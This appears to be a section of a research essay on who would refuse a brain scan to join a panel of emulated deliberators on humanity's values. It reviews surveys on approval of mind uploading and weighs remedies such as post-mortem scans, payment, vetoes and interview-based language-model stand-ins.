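### Judging a scientist who uploads himself

The Finnish cognitive scientist Michael Laakasuo has led most of this research. His group's first report, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), covers four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who sends a swarm of tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy what each neuron does into a computer. When they have replaced every neuron, the machines shut down, the scientist's body collapses, and he wakes up inside the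 computer.

Participants then rated nine or ten statements about the scientist from 1 to 7, such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". Each participant's approval score is the average of these ratings. The table shows how much approval changed with each extra point on three other seven-point scales. The figures are adjusted for other traits, which differed between studies.

| Participants | Number | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
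|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 268 | −0.25 | Not reported | +0.10 |
| Visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland | 160 | −0.27 | Not measured | +0.24 |
| Visitors to the same library | 221 | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| Members of Finnish student associations | 303 | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

The purity scale measures how much people care about decency, chastity and sanctity when they judge right and wrong. Someone who scored three points higher on it would approve of the upload roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points less. The effect is modest, but it appeared in both countries. It matters for a panel on humanity's values because the panel would have to discuss whether an act can be degrading even if it harms nobody, and people who think so seem more likely to object to uploading.

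The link between sexual disgust and disapproval of mind uploading is harder to understand. The scale measures how disgusting people find things like hearing two strangers having sex, which has no obvious connection with computers. Disgust at germs and dirt did not predict disapproval, so people were probably not just squeamish about machines in the blood. *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021) reports that Laakasuo's group has found the link repeatedly and still cannot explain it.

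Laakasuo and colleagues report that religiosity predicted disapproval in the American sample but not in the Finnish one. This is true after adjusting for moral attitudes, but before that adjustment more religious Finns also approved less. The adjustment removed the effect among Finns, because concern for purity and respect for authority explained it, but some of the effect remained among Americans. The difference would matter little to a panel's organiser, since devout Finns who refuse because of their views on purity would still be missing from the panel.

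The researchers also varied the story. It made no clear difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In another experiment, half the participants read that his brain activity stopped while his heart kept beating, and the other half read that both stopped. Approval was about the same in both groups. The scientist lost his living brain in both versions, so the result doesn't show whether people care if a scan is destructive. The experiment was also small. If answers varied as much as in a later study, it could easily have missed a difference of less than half a point.

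One finding from the same experiment is best ignored. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading more, and infer that readers saw uploading as extending life rather than ending it. But all four statements on their suicide scale favour allowing suicide, and they describe high scores as approval of it. If that description is right, the result is reversed, and people who accept suicide approve of uploading more. Either way, the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for moral attitudes.

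### Utilitarians and manipulators

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021, *The dark path to eternal life*) gave a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. They also asked about 12 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push a large stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five workmen. People who accepted such sacrifices, which the researchers call utilitarian, tended to approve more of the upload. The correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to approve less, with a correlation of −0.32.

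The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that people with psychopathic traits would approve more of mind uploading. That link was weak and disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tested Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculating self-interest, which they measured with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". It correlated with approval at 0.18, and the link remained when they controlled for other traits. They had not predicted this link, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

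Laakasuo and colleagues think the result supports a worry among AI safety researchers that uploading will attract callous people who would abuse it. The story suggests another explanation. Its hero, Henry Willington, experiments on himself in 2050 because getting permits for human experiments would take too long. Two of the nine statements are about whether he should be punished and whether the law should allow what he did. Someone with little respect for rules might forgive Henry for skipping the permits without particularly liking uploads. Separating the two attitudes would require a version of the story in which he waits for permission.

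The utilitarian result bears more directly on the panel, because emulated deliberators would debate questions such as whether a few people may be sacrificed for many, and people who say yes seem to be more comfortable with emulation. Conservatives were also slightly more opposed to the upload than liberals, even after the researchers controlled for sexual disgust and utilitarian views.

### Belief in an afterlife

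The same 1,007 people also said what they thought happens after death. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) compared the approval scores of three groups.

| Belief about death | Number of people | Average approval (1 to 7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conscious personality ends | 298 | 4.58 | 4.41 to 4.74 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 | 4.07 to 4.36 |
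| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 | 3.75 to 4.06 |

The differences between the groups are small, though larger than chance would easily explain. Believers' average rating was close to the midpoint of 4, so on average they neither approved nor condemned. Judging by the published figures, belief about the afterlife accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval, compared with about 7% for utilitarian views and 10% for sexual disgust among the same people. An organiser who watched only for missing believers could therefore overlook a larger loss of people with particular moral attitudes.

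The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, so it was exploratory. The sample was also unusually secular, with 65% atheists or agnostics and 24% monotheists. The study can't show which religions are more opposed, because it counts Christians, Muslims and Jews together as monotheists and puts believers in rebirth in the same group as believers in resurrection. Believers who take paid online surveys in English may be less strict than most, in which case the worldwide gap would be larger.

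Like believers, people who felt that their lives matter in the larger scheme of the universe approved less of mind uploading, whatever they believed about death. The researchers suggest that such people may already expect to leave a legacy and so have less use for immortality. If so, they might respond better to an invitation to help humanity than to an offer of endless life, but the study did not test this.

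### From approving to agreeing

Someone could approve of Henry's upload but refuse a brain scan themselves, just as many people think others should be free to climb Everest but would never go. Someone could also condemn Henry for skipping the permits but accept a government-approved scan.

The story also removes the main danger, because the narrator says that Henry wakes up in the computer and readers don't have to decide whether he survives. An invitee would get no such assurance. The machines also replace Henry's neurons gradually, which Chalmers trusts more than a destructive scan. And Henry chooses to upload himself for his own reasons, rather than to give a copy to an institution that wants it to deliberate for centuries.

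These differences make it likely that far fewer people would accept a scan than approve of Henry, but they don't show which groups would have the largest drop. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues point out that people rarely condemn things merely because they don't need them. Someone who doesn't need glasses doesn't object to others wearing them. A believer could likewise approve of uploading but not want it for herself, because she already expects to live on after death. If many believers feel this way, the gap between believers and non-believers would be wider for acceptance than for approval.

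Thornton and colleagues asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body were dying. The participants had first spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploaded men, using clips from a television drama and a video game. Thirty-eight percent said they would upload, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in the researchers' 2020 survey. The rise may reflect the clips, the different participants or chance, so it is weak evidence that uploading is becoming more popular.

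Survey participants ranked being there for loved ones after death as by far the most appealing feature of uploading. Their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, followed by life losing its meaning. A panel member who spent centuries debating at high speed would have little contact with living relatives, so people might find joining a panel less appealing than these figures suggest.

Some participants turned down both immortality and a fixed extension of life for religious reasons. One said that God had a plan for their life and "I am only supposed to live a certain amount of time". This objection to living longer would also apply to a non-destructive scan if the emulation counted as the same person. Such a person might more easily accept an emulation that ran only during the deliberation, though others would regard stopping it as killing.

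Living forever also seems to appeal more to the rich. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) reports a consumer survey in which 41% of higher-income Americans said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever. The figure for lower-income Americans was 19%, according to Futurism. An organiser could use a quota to correct for income. But if these respondents overstated their willingness as much as those in the Irish survey on citizens' assemblies, far fewer than 41% would accept.

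### How rare acceptance can widen a gap

If very few people agree to be scanned, a small difference in average willingness between groups can become a large difference among volunteers. The following calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that willingness to be scanned differs between the three belief groups as much as approval of Henry does, which no survey has shown.

Suppose that willingness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each group. The published confidence interval for non-believers implies a standard deviation of about 1.45 points:

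(4.74 − 4.41) / (2 × 1.96) × √298 ≈ 1.45

The gap of 0.67 points between non-believers and believers is therefore about 0.46 standard deviations. Suppose that willingness is normally distributed in each group and that everyone above a certain cut-off accepts. If 3% of non-believers accept, the cut-off is 1.88 standard deviations above their average. It is then 1.88 + 0.46 = 2.34 standard deviations above the average for believers, so about 1% of believers accept. The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

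| Non-believers who accept | Uncertain people who accept | Believers who accept | Non-believers' rate divided by believers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 32% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| 3% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 5.2 |

The ratio grows because a bell curve's tail thins faster the further out one goes. At the 3% cut-off, the approval score would have to be about 7.3, but the scale ends at 7. The calculation therefore has to treat willingness as a variable that underlies the answers and can exceed the top of the scale.

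The result also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. A logistic distribution resembles a bell curve but has slightly fatter tails. With the same averages and standard deviation, 1.3% of believers would pass a cut-off that 3% of non-believers pass, and the ratio between the two rates would never exceed about 2.3, however rare acceptance became. A survey of 1,007 people is too small to show which shape is right for the most extreme one in a thousand. But if some believers would refuse on any terms, the ratio could be much higher than in the table.

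Extra invitations or quotas based on belief in an afterlife could correct even a ratio of five, but the volunteers in every group would still be unusual in other ways. If willingness were as correlated with utilitarian views as approval of Henry is, and the most willing 1% of people volunteered, the average volunteer would be more utilitarian than about three-quarters of the public. On the same assumptions, the average volunteer would be more Machiavellian than about two-thirds of the public.

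### Brain chips and countries outside the West

Laakasuo and colleagues recruited Americans and Finns for their first studies and native English speakers for the later ones. Researchers have asked about brain chips in a much wider range of countries, though a chip neither copies a person nor kills them.

Answers to these questions depend heavily on the wording. In 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults, and six in ten said they would consider a brain chip if they could turn it on and off (Vanian, 2022, *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*). When the polling company YouGov asked about a commercial brain chip in February 2024, without mentioning a switch, only 11% of Americans said they would consider one. Thornton and colleagues cite an earlier Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans did not want an implant to improve their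 concentration. The surveys differed in other ways too, but people may well be more willing to accept a technology they can stop. No one can reverse a destructive scan, but an organiser using a non-destructive one could at least let volunteers delete the record before anyone ran it.

YouGov asked the same question in 17 countries and territories, and Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, gives some of the results.

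| Place | Would consider a brain chip |
|---|---|
| India | 38% |
| Indonesia | 35% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| Great Britain | 11% |
| United States | 11% |
| All 17 places | 20% |

The three places with the highest figures are much more religious than Britain. If devout people generally disliked putting technology into the brain, one would expect the opposite order. But the Indian sample represents only city dwellers and the Indonesian one only internet users, and most residents of the Emirates are foreigners. Simeon breaks the answers down by country and sex but not by religion, so the most devout Indonesians may have been the ones who said no.

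These figures are still a reason not to use answers from Finns and Americans to predict how Indonesians would respond to an invitation. A Muslim in Jakarta might welcome a chip that helps her while she is alive, and even a non-destructive scan, but refuse to let anyone cut up her brain after death.

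## Whether refusers are owed a place, and how they could have one

A panel can lack people with a particular belief without anyone having wronged them. One argument for leaving refusals alone is that an invitation lottery already gives everyone an equal chance, which Khoban and Ryan, in *The Duty to Serve*, count among the main advantages of choosing decision-makers by lot. Someone who declines has used a freedom, as a non-voter does, and laws still bind non-voters. Pressing refusers to reconsider would mean pressing them to have their brains scanned and emulated, which seems worse than leaving them out. Reserving seats for them might also be unfair to volunteers, who accept the scan and its risks in order to have a say and might reasonably object if refusers got the same say without being scanned.

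### When declining does not give up a claim

This argument is weak because taking part demands more of some people than of others. Suppose a country allows voting only on one day, which is always a holy day on which one community's religion forbids writing and travel. Every member has the legal right to vote, but none of them votes. Few people would say that they had waived their say, because they could vote only by breaking a religious duty, which nobody else had to do. A Muslim who believes that cutting a corpse is forbidden is in the same position if a post-mortem scan is the only way onto the panel.

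Canada came close to this in 2019, when a general election fell on the Jewish festival of Shemini Atzeret. Orthodox Jews may not vote or campaign on that day, or ask another Jew to do it for them. The Federal Court's *Aryeh-Bain v Canada (Attorney General)* (2019) gives an estimate of 75,000 affected voters. Two of the advance polling days also fell on the Sabbath or a festival. An Orthodox candidate and an Orthodox voter wanted the Chief Electoral Officer to recommend moving the election by a week, but he preferred to help people vote early. B'nai Brith, a Jewish organisation that joined the case, argued that early voters can't take account of what happens late in a campaign. The court ordered the Chief Electoral Officer to reconsider because it could not tell whether he had weighed the applicants' rights against his duties. JURIST's *Canada’s Chief Electoral Officer declines to move election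 day* (2019) reports that he reconsidered and kept the date.

Orthodox Canadians could at least vote on other days, but an organiser who accepts only scanned members gives refusers no alternative. However, officials can move an election, with some trouble over staff and polling places, whereas nobody can make an emulation without a scan. If there is no harmless way to include refusers, the organiser does no wrong by not offering one, but their refusal still isn't consent to whatever the panel decides.

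The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on a similar question. In 1963 it ruled that South Carolina could not deny unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays, because this made her choose between her religion and her benefits. In 1990 it ruled that states generally need not exempt believers from a neutral law that applies to everyone. A defender of the waiver argument could cite the later case, since everyone faces the same scan and nobody designed it to keep Muslims out. But the law in that case banned a drug, whereas a scan requirement controls who helps write the rules, so the people it keeps out also lose the usual means of changing it.

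The argument from the burden of being scanned doesn't cover everyone who refuses. An invitee who finds the project boring has lost nothing he wanted. Someone who is afraid of dying in a destructive scan faces a very heavy burden, but people of almost every worldview face it too.

There are also limits to what a refuser could waive. Declining a seat doesn't mean agreeing to be bound forever by the people who took one, and refusers can't give up the claims of grandchildren who were never invited. The rest of humanity also has an interest in hearing from refusers. If the panel has to decide whether copies may settle questions for the living, it needs the best arguments on both sides, even if refusers are owed nothing.

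This supports the view that people whose convictions rule out a scan should have some way to be heard without one, but it does not give refusers a right to seats in proportion to their numbers.

### Whether outsiders would accept a skewed panel

Organisers also have a practical reason to care about refusers, since a panel achieves little if nobody accepts its conclusions. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested how bias in an assembly's make-up affects acceptance. In late 2022, 1,308 people in Ireland read about an invented decision on a universal basic income. In one version parliament decided alone. In the others it first consulted an assembly, which either matched the population or had 5 or 20 percentage points too many graduates or too many people who disagreed with the reader about basic income. The decision always went against what the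 reader wanted, because people who get their way rarely question the procedure.

In Germann's study, consulting an assembly that matched the population raised readers' ratings of the process's fairness by about 0.6 standard deviations. If opponents were over-represented by 5 percentage points, that gain fell by roughly half, and at 20 points it disappeared. Over-representing graduates by 5 points also cut it roughly in half. The quota-filled panel in the earlier invented example under-represented one view by 14 points, which is between the 5- and 20-point cases. If people judged that panel as Germann's readers judged the assemblies, those who held the under-represented view would probably think that consulting it added little to the fairness of the process.

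An experiment on a real assembly found much weaker effects. During Luxembourg's national climate assembly in 2022, researchers told each of about 1,900 survey respondents one of six true facts about its members and told another 326 nothing. One fact was that 77% of members put protecting the environment before jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the public put the economy first. None of the facts significantly changed how willing people were, on average, to accept the assembly's recommendations.

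Some groups did react. People who already supported the assembly became less willing when they learned that it had too few less-educated members, or too many environmentalists or government supporters. Doubters' willingness rose from 5.9 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale when they learned that it had the right proportions of citizens and foreigners. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were six facts and several subgroups to compare.

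The two experiments also put people in different situations. Germann's readers had just seen a decision go against them, and in some versions the assembly was tilted towards the winning side. The Luxembourgers had no decision to dislike yet, and most of what they were told about the panel had little to do with whether its members agreed with them. People who refused a scan and then disliked the panel's conclusions would be more like Germann's readers. Both experiments measure how people react when told who is on a panel, so an organiser who kept quiet about its make-up might still win acceptance for a badly skewed panel.

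### Changing the scan

If organisers scan volunteers only after they have died of other causes, they no longer have to ask anyone to die, and they avoid most of the legal problems. People who object to cutting into dead bodies, to copying people or to the panel's authority would still refuse.

Waiting would also fill the panel slowly and unevenly. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so ten years after the invitation lottery only 7 or 8% of invitees would have died, most of them old. Age quotas could bring in people who died at 25, but many of them would have died from accidents, violence or poverty, so they would not be typical of people their age. Organisers would also lose volunteers with severe brain damage from dementia. Waiting for every invitee to die would take about a century, and the panel would then represent a generation that no longer existed. Its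 members might also care less than living people do about food, illness and other bodily concerns.

A non-destructive scan, if anyone could build one, would meet the objections to killing and to cutting. The volunteer could also listen to the emulation and complain if it seemed altered, which might reassure some people who distrust the organisers. But the scan would record a living person's secrets. Dissidents and undocumented migrants have far more to fear from that than comfortable citizens of a democracy, and might prefer to be scanned after death, when the police can no longer arrest them. Offering both kinds of scan would therefore reach more people than offering only the non-destructive one.

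### Payment and religious approval

Payment compensates people for their time and gives indifferent people a reason to reply. It does little to persuade those who refuse out of conviction, and it could put off some believers who would otherwise accept. When the Islamic jurists in Jeddah allowed transplants in 1988, they also forbade the sale of organs. A Muslim willing to give his brain for a scan might conclude that he is forbidden to sell it.

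Paying volunteers introduces a new bias, towards people who need money. A fee of $10,000 is a bonus for someone in Boston but many years' income for a farmer in Malawi. Organisers could scale the fee to local incomes, but they would then be paying people different amounts for the same thing. If the scan happens after death, the money would go to the heirs, which gives relatives a reason to pressure the volunteer. Help with the funeral, which one brain bank already offers, looks less like a purchase and goes to people who have just had a death in the family.

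Approval from a religious authority would help only believers who would accept a scan if they were sure their religion allowed it. Religious rulings on organ donation seem to have made the most difference where governments acted on them. Approval would not help people who distrust the organisers, and a mufti who permits the scan has not thereby agreed that the copy may make decisions.

It could also make a faith's seats less representative. Suppose a reform-minded council approves of scanning and its stricter rivals condemn it. Most of the volunteers would then come from the reformist side, and the organiser's choice of which council to ask would have influenced which version of the faith the panel heard. A council with that much influence might also demand some control over who volunteers in return for its approval.

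### Why jury duty is a poor model

Compulsion is the only remedy that attacks non-response bias directly, because there is none if nobody can refuse.

Supporters of compulsory assemblies compare them with juries. In an online debate about the refusals that Jacquet studied, one supporter argued that lawmaking by "atypical enthusiasts" is a form of aristocracy and that service should be a paid civic duty. An opponent replied that you can force people to attend but not to participate, and that conscripts may feel entitled to use their power for their own benefit. Another commentator suggested compulsory service for short bodies that hear both sides and vote, and voluntary service for bodies that sit for a year or more. *The case for citizen duty* (Mazor, 2020) proposes legally requiring every citizen to spend one day in moderated political discussion before major elections, and defends this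 restriction of liberty by comparing it with jury duty.

These proposals are plausible because jurors lose only some days and are not physically harmed. A compulsory destructive scan would kill people who had done nothing wrong. A compulsory post-mortem scan would override the wishes of the dead and their families to obtain one brain, which the organiser could replace by drawing another name.

A compulsory non-destructive scan would injure nobody, but the resulting emulation would remember refusing. Organisers would have to keep it on the panel against its will, for what it might experience as centuries, or edit it until it cooperated. If they edited it, it would no longer represent the person who refused. If it declined to speak, the panel would still lack that person's view.

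Exemptions for conscience would avoid some of this but would bring the bias back. In 1963 the US Supreme Court told Minnesota's highest court to reconsider the case of a woman who had refused jury service because she believed the Bible told her not to judge others. The Minnesota court then exempted people whose religion forbids them to serve. A similar exemption from scanning would excuse everyone with a principled objection but still conscript people who merely found the idea unpleasant.

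Governments could more easily defend a compulsory questionnaire. Many already require people to complete a census, although Britain makes the question on religion voluntary. A country that adopted Mazor's day of discussion could use an hour of it to ask refusers what they believe. The organiser would then know how far the panel's opinions differed from the population's, but the panel would still have nobody to argue for the opinions it lacked.

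### Members who are never scanned

Organisers could seat refusers as living members, but these members might struggle to keep up with the emulations. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience nearly 17 hours while a living member thought about a question for one minute, and about 19 years between weekly meetings.

But emulations could slow down. If they ran at ordinary speed for one full day each month to talk with living members, they would lose 12 days a year and still fit about 967 years of discussion into it. The living members would have more trouble keeping up with the content, because they would get one day to absorb roughly 80 years of the emulations' work. They would probably have to rely on summaries written by the emulations they were there to challenge.

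Organisers would also need a rule for filling these seats. Some political theorists have proposed filling part of a parliament by lot from among non-voters, in proportion to how many people did not vote. If organisers applied this rule in the invented example, where 2.64% of invitees accept a scan, refusers would get 97 of the 100 seats. A better rule might reserve fewer seats for living people, with some for each major reason for refusing. People who are busy or dislike meetings would still decline, as they do with citizens' assemblies, but nobody would decline because of the scan.

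A veto would be less work for living members, because they wouldn't have to follow the whole discussion. An assembly of living people could review the panel's conclusions before anyone acted on them. This would suit Catholics who think emulations may advise but not decide, and it would limit the damage that dishonest organisers could do. Some refusers would reject even this, because sitting in the assembly would imply that the panel had some authority.

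A veto also favours leaving things as they are. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could block all of a session's legislation, and historians often blame this for paralysing the state. Under Belgium's milder rule, three-quarters of the members of one language group in parliament can suspend a bill by declaring that it could seriously damage relations between the communities, and the government then has 30 days to respond.

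A right to delay decisions would give refusers a proper hearing without letting a small group rule everyone else. A full veto is easier to justify when a decision would be irreversible, since people can reconsider a proposal they have blocked but can't undo a permanent mistake. But if the present arrangements are harming someone, such as emulations without legal rights, delay does them serious further harm.

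### Spokespeople chosen by communities

A community that refuses could also choose its own representative, who need not be scanned and could sit among the living members. This would fit Māori ideas about who may speak for an iwi better than a lottery would. A community that distrusts the organisers might still trust a representative it had chosen and could recall.

The organisation that speaks for a community can misjudge what its members want, as the Canadian election dispute shows. According to the Federal Court, the Centre for Israel and Jewish Affairs warned election officials in August 2018 that the date clashed with the festival, but said it was not asking for a change. In March 2019 an internal email recorded that officials would keep the date because the community seemed "happy" to explore other ways of voting. A month later the Orthodox candidate asked for a new date. The Centre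 then consulted rabbis and made the same request, but the Chief Electoral Officer replied that the election was too near to move. Organisers who dealt only with official spokespeople could misjudge a community in the same way, and if their panel settled humanity's values, there might be no later chance to correct the mistake.

Spokespeople also tend to be senior, and in many religions male, so women, young people and doubters could lose seats that a lottery would have given them. Letting all adult members vote for the representative would reduce this problem. New Zealand has had separate Māori seats in parliament since 1867, and voters of Māori descent can choose whether to register for them.

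Refusers without an organisation would gain nothing. People who refuse because they fear death or dislike intrusion have no synod or council, and most don't think of themselves as a group.

### Models built from interviews

Organisers could also interview refusers and have a language model answer as each of them would, though this would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, with the person's own. Participants answered the survey again two weeks later, because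 people don't always give the same answers twice.

The original version of the study reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this means the models were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers, not that they got 85% of the answers right. The current version uses a newer model, which matched 69.4% of answers from interviews alone. Participants matched 79.5% of their own, so the model scored 87% on the same scale. But always guessing the most common answer would match 59.3%, or 75% on that scale. A model given only demographic facts about each person matched 60.4%, so the interview added nine percentage points.

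Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a model of each person from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and the models in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their model's averaged only about 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, these models scored 0.748, models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

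Peng and colleagues also found that the models were less accurate for poorer and less educated people, and for those whose politics or religious attendance were far from moderate. Compared with the people they imitated, the models also tended to give answers that treated technology as safe and under human control. This bias would be a problem in a stand-in for someone who had refused a brain scan, since that person may have refused out of distrust of technology.

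Richer information partly fixes this. When Park and colleagues combined interviews with survey answers, accuracy rose to 72.8%, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. The gaps by income and political ideology also shrank. Religious attendance was the exception, with a gap that grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. With interviews alone, the gap between racial groups was 1.8 points wider than with demographic facts.

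Even the combined models exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26 among the participants. An imitation of a conservative believer would therefore tend to hold more predictably conservative views than the believer does.

Models may also leave out religious reasoning. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that language models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lack religious content. Nobody had told those models to imitate a believer. But if a model imitating a devout person reverts to its defaults where an interview gives no guidance, it might omit that person's religious reasons on the new questions a panel would raise.

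Matching someone's survey answers is also much easier than deliberating as they would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes models of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. It concludes that three properties are separate: looking like a deliberation, matching the population, and changing one's views because of what others say. A panel of models could therefore produce a convincing debate in which the arguments had little effect on who changed sides. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the related criticism that people who propose language models as citizens' digital representatives assume the models reason roughly as citizens would.

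Models look more useful for reminding a panel of views it lacks. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability a tool that followed the conversation and raised points on behalf of absent groups. Participants said that it brought up perspectives they had not considered, but that its comments were sometimes too general. They also worried about relying on it too much.

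A living refuser could also correct a model. On the platform described in *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent interviews a user and then takes part in discussions while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct the result at any time. If the debate ran at a thousand times human speed, though, decades of it could pass before anyone noticed a mistake.

### Whether refusers would agree to be modelled

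People who refused because the scan would kill them or cut up their bodies could give an interview without either happening. The choices of people who refused to be copied are harder to predict. Someone who thinks an emulation would be an impostor might prefer a language model, because nobody would mistake it for them. Someone who objects to any machine speaking in their name would probably like a language model less than an emulation, because it would be based on less information about them. Someone who denies that emulations have the right to decide for humanity would be very unlikely to give a chatbot a vote, but might agree to a model that the panel could question as a non-voting witness.

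No published survey seems to have asked people who refused a scan whether they would accept this. The closest evidence is that nearly three times as many Ghanaians and Nigerians would share images of their brain as would donate it. Many people therefore treat information differently from tissue.

Distrust of scans would carry over to interviews. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues agreed to academic use only, and the researchers have not released the interviews or the models. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour. Stanford University holds the data, which is still limited to academic use, but a suspicious refuser could point out that this limit depends on people keeping a promise. Even without that worry, some people would not give a two-hour interview to an AI. Only 2.3% of the participants lacked a high-school diploma, against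 a target of 10.6%.

Organisers could build models of refusers without asking them, from demographic facts or from what they had published. This would assume that the refusal covered only the scan, but many refusers would have meant that they did not want a machine to speak for them at all. Models built only from demographic facts would also do little better than always guessing the most common answer, as Park and colleagues found. If organisers need only the argument, they could give the panel signed essays by people who hold the missing view, with the writers' permission.

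### Remedies against objections

In the table, "yes" means the remedy would remove the objection for most people who hold it. The entries are judgements based on comparisons, since nobody has tried any of these remedies with emulated deliberators.

| Remedy | Dying in the scan | Cutting the dead | Being copied | Copies deciding for humanity | Distrust of organisers | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
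| Post-mortem scan | Yes | No | No | No | No | Towards the old and the ill |
| Non-destructive scan | Yes | Yes | No | No | Slightly | Against people with dangerous secrets |
| Payment | No | No | No | No | No | Towards people who need money |
| Religious approval | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Slightly | Towards followers of the approving authority |
| Compulsory service | Overrides it | Overrides it | Overrides it | Overrides it | Makes it worse | Against conscientious objectors, if exempt |
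| Unscanned members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Towards people with time to serve |
| Veto for a living assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Towards leaving things as they are |
| Unscanned spokespeople | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Towards leaders and organised groups |
| Models built from interviews | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Towards stereotypes and trust in technology |
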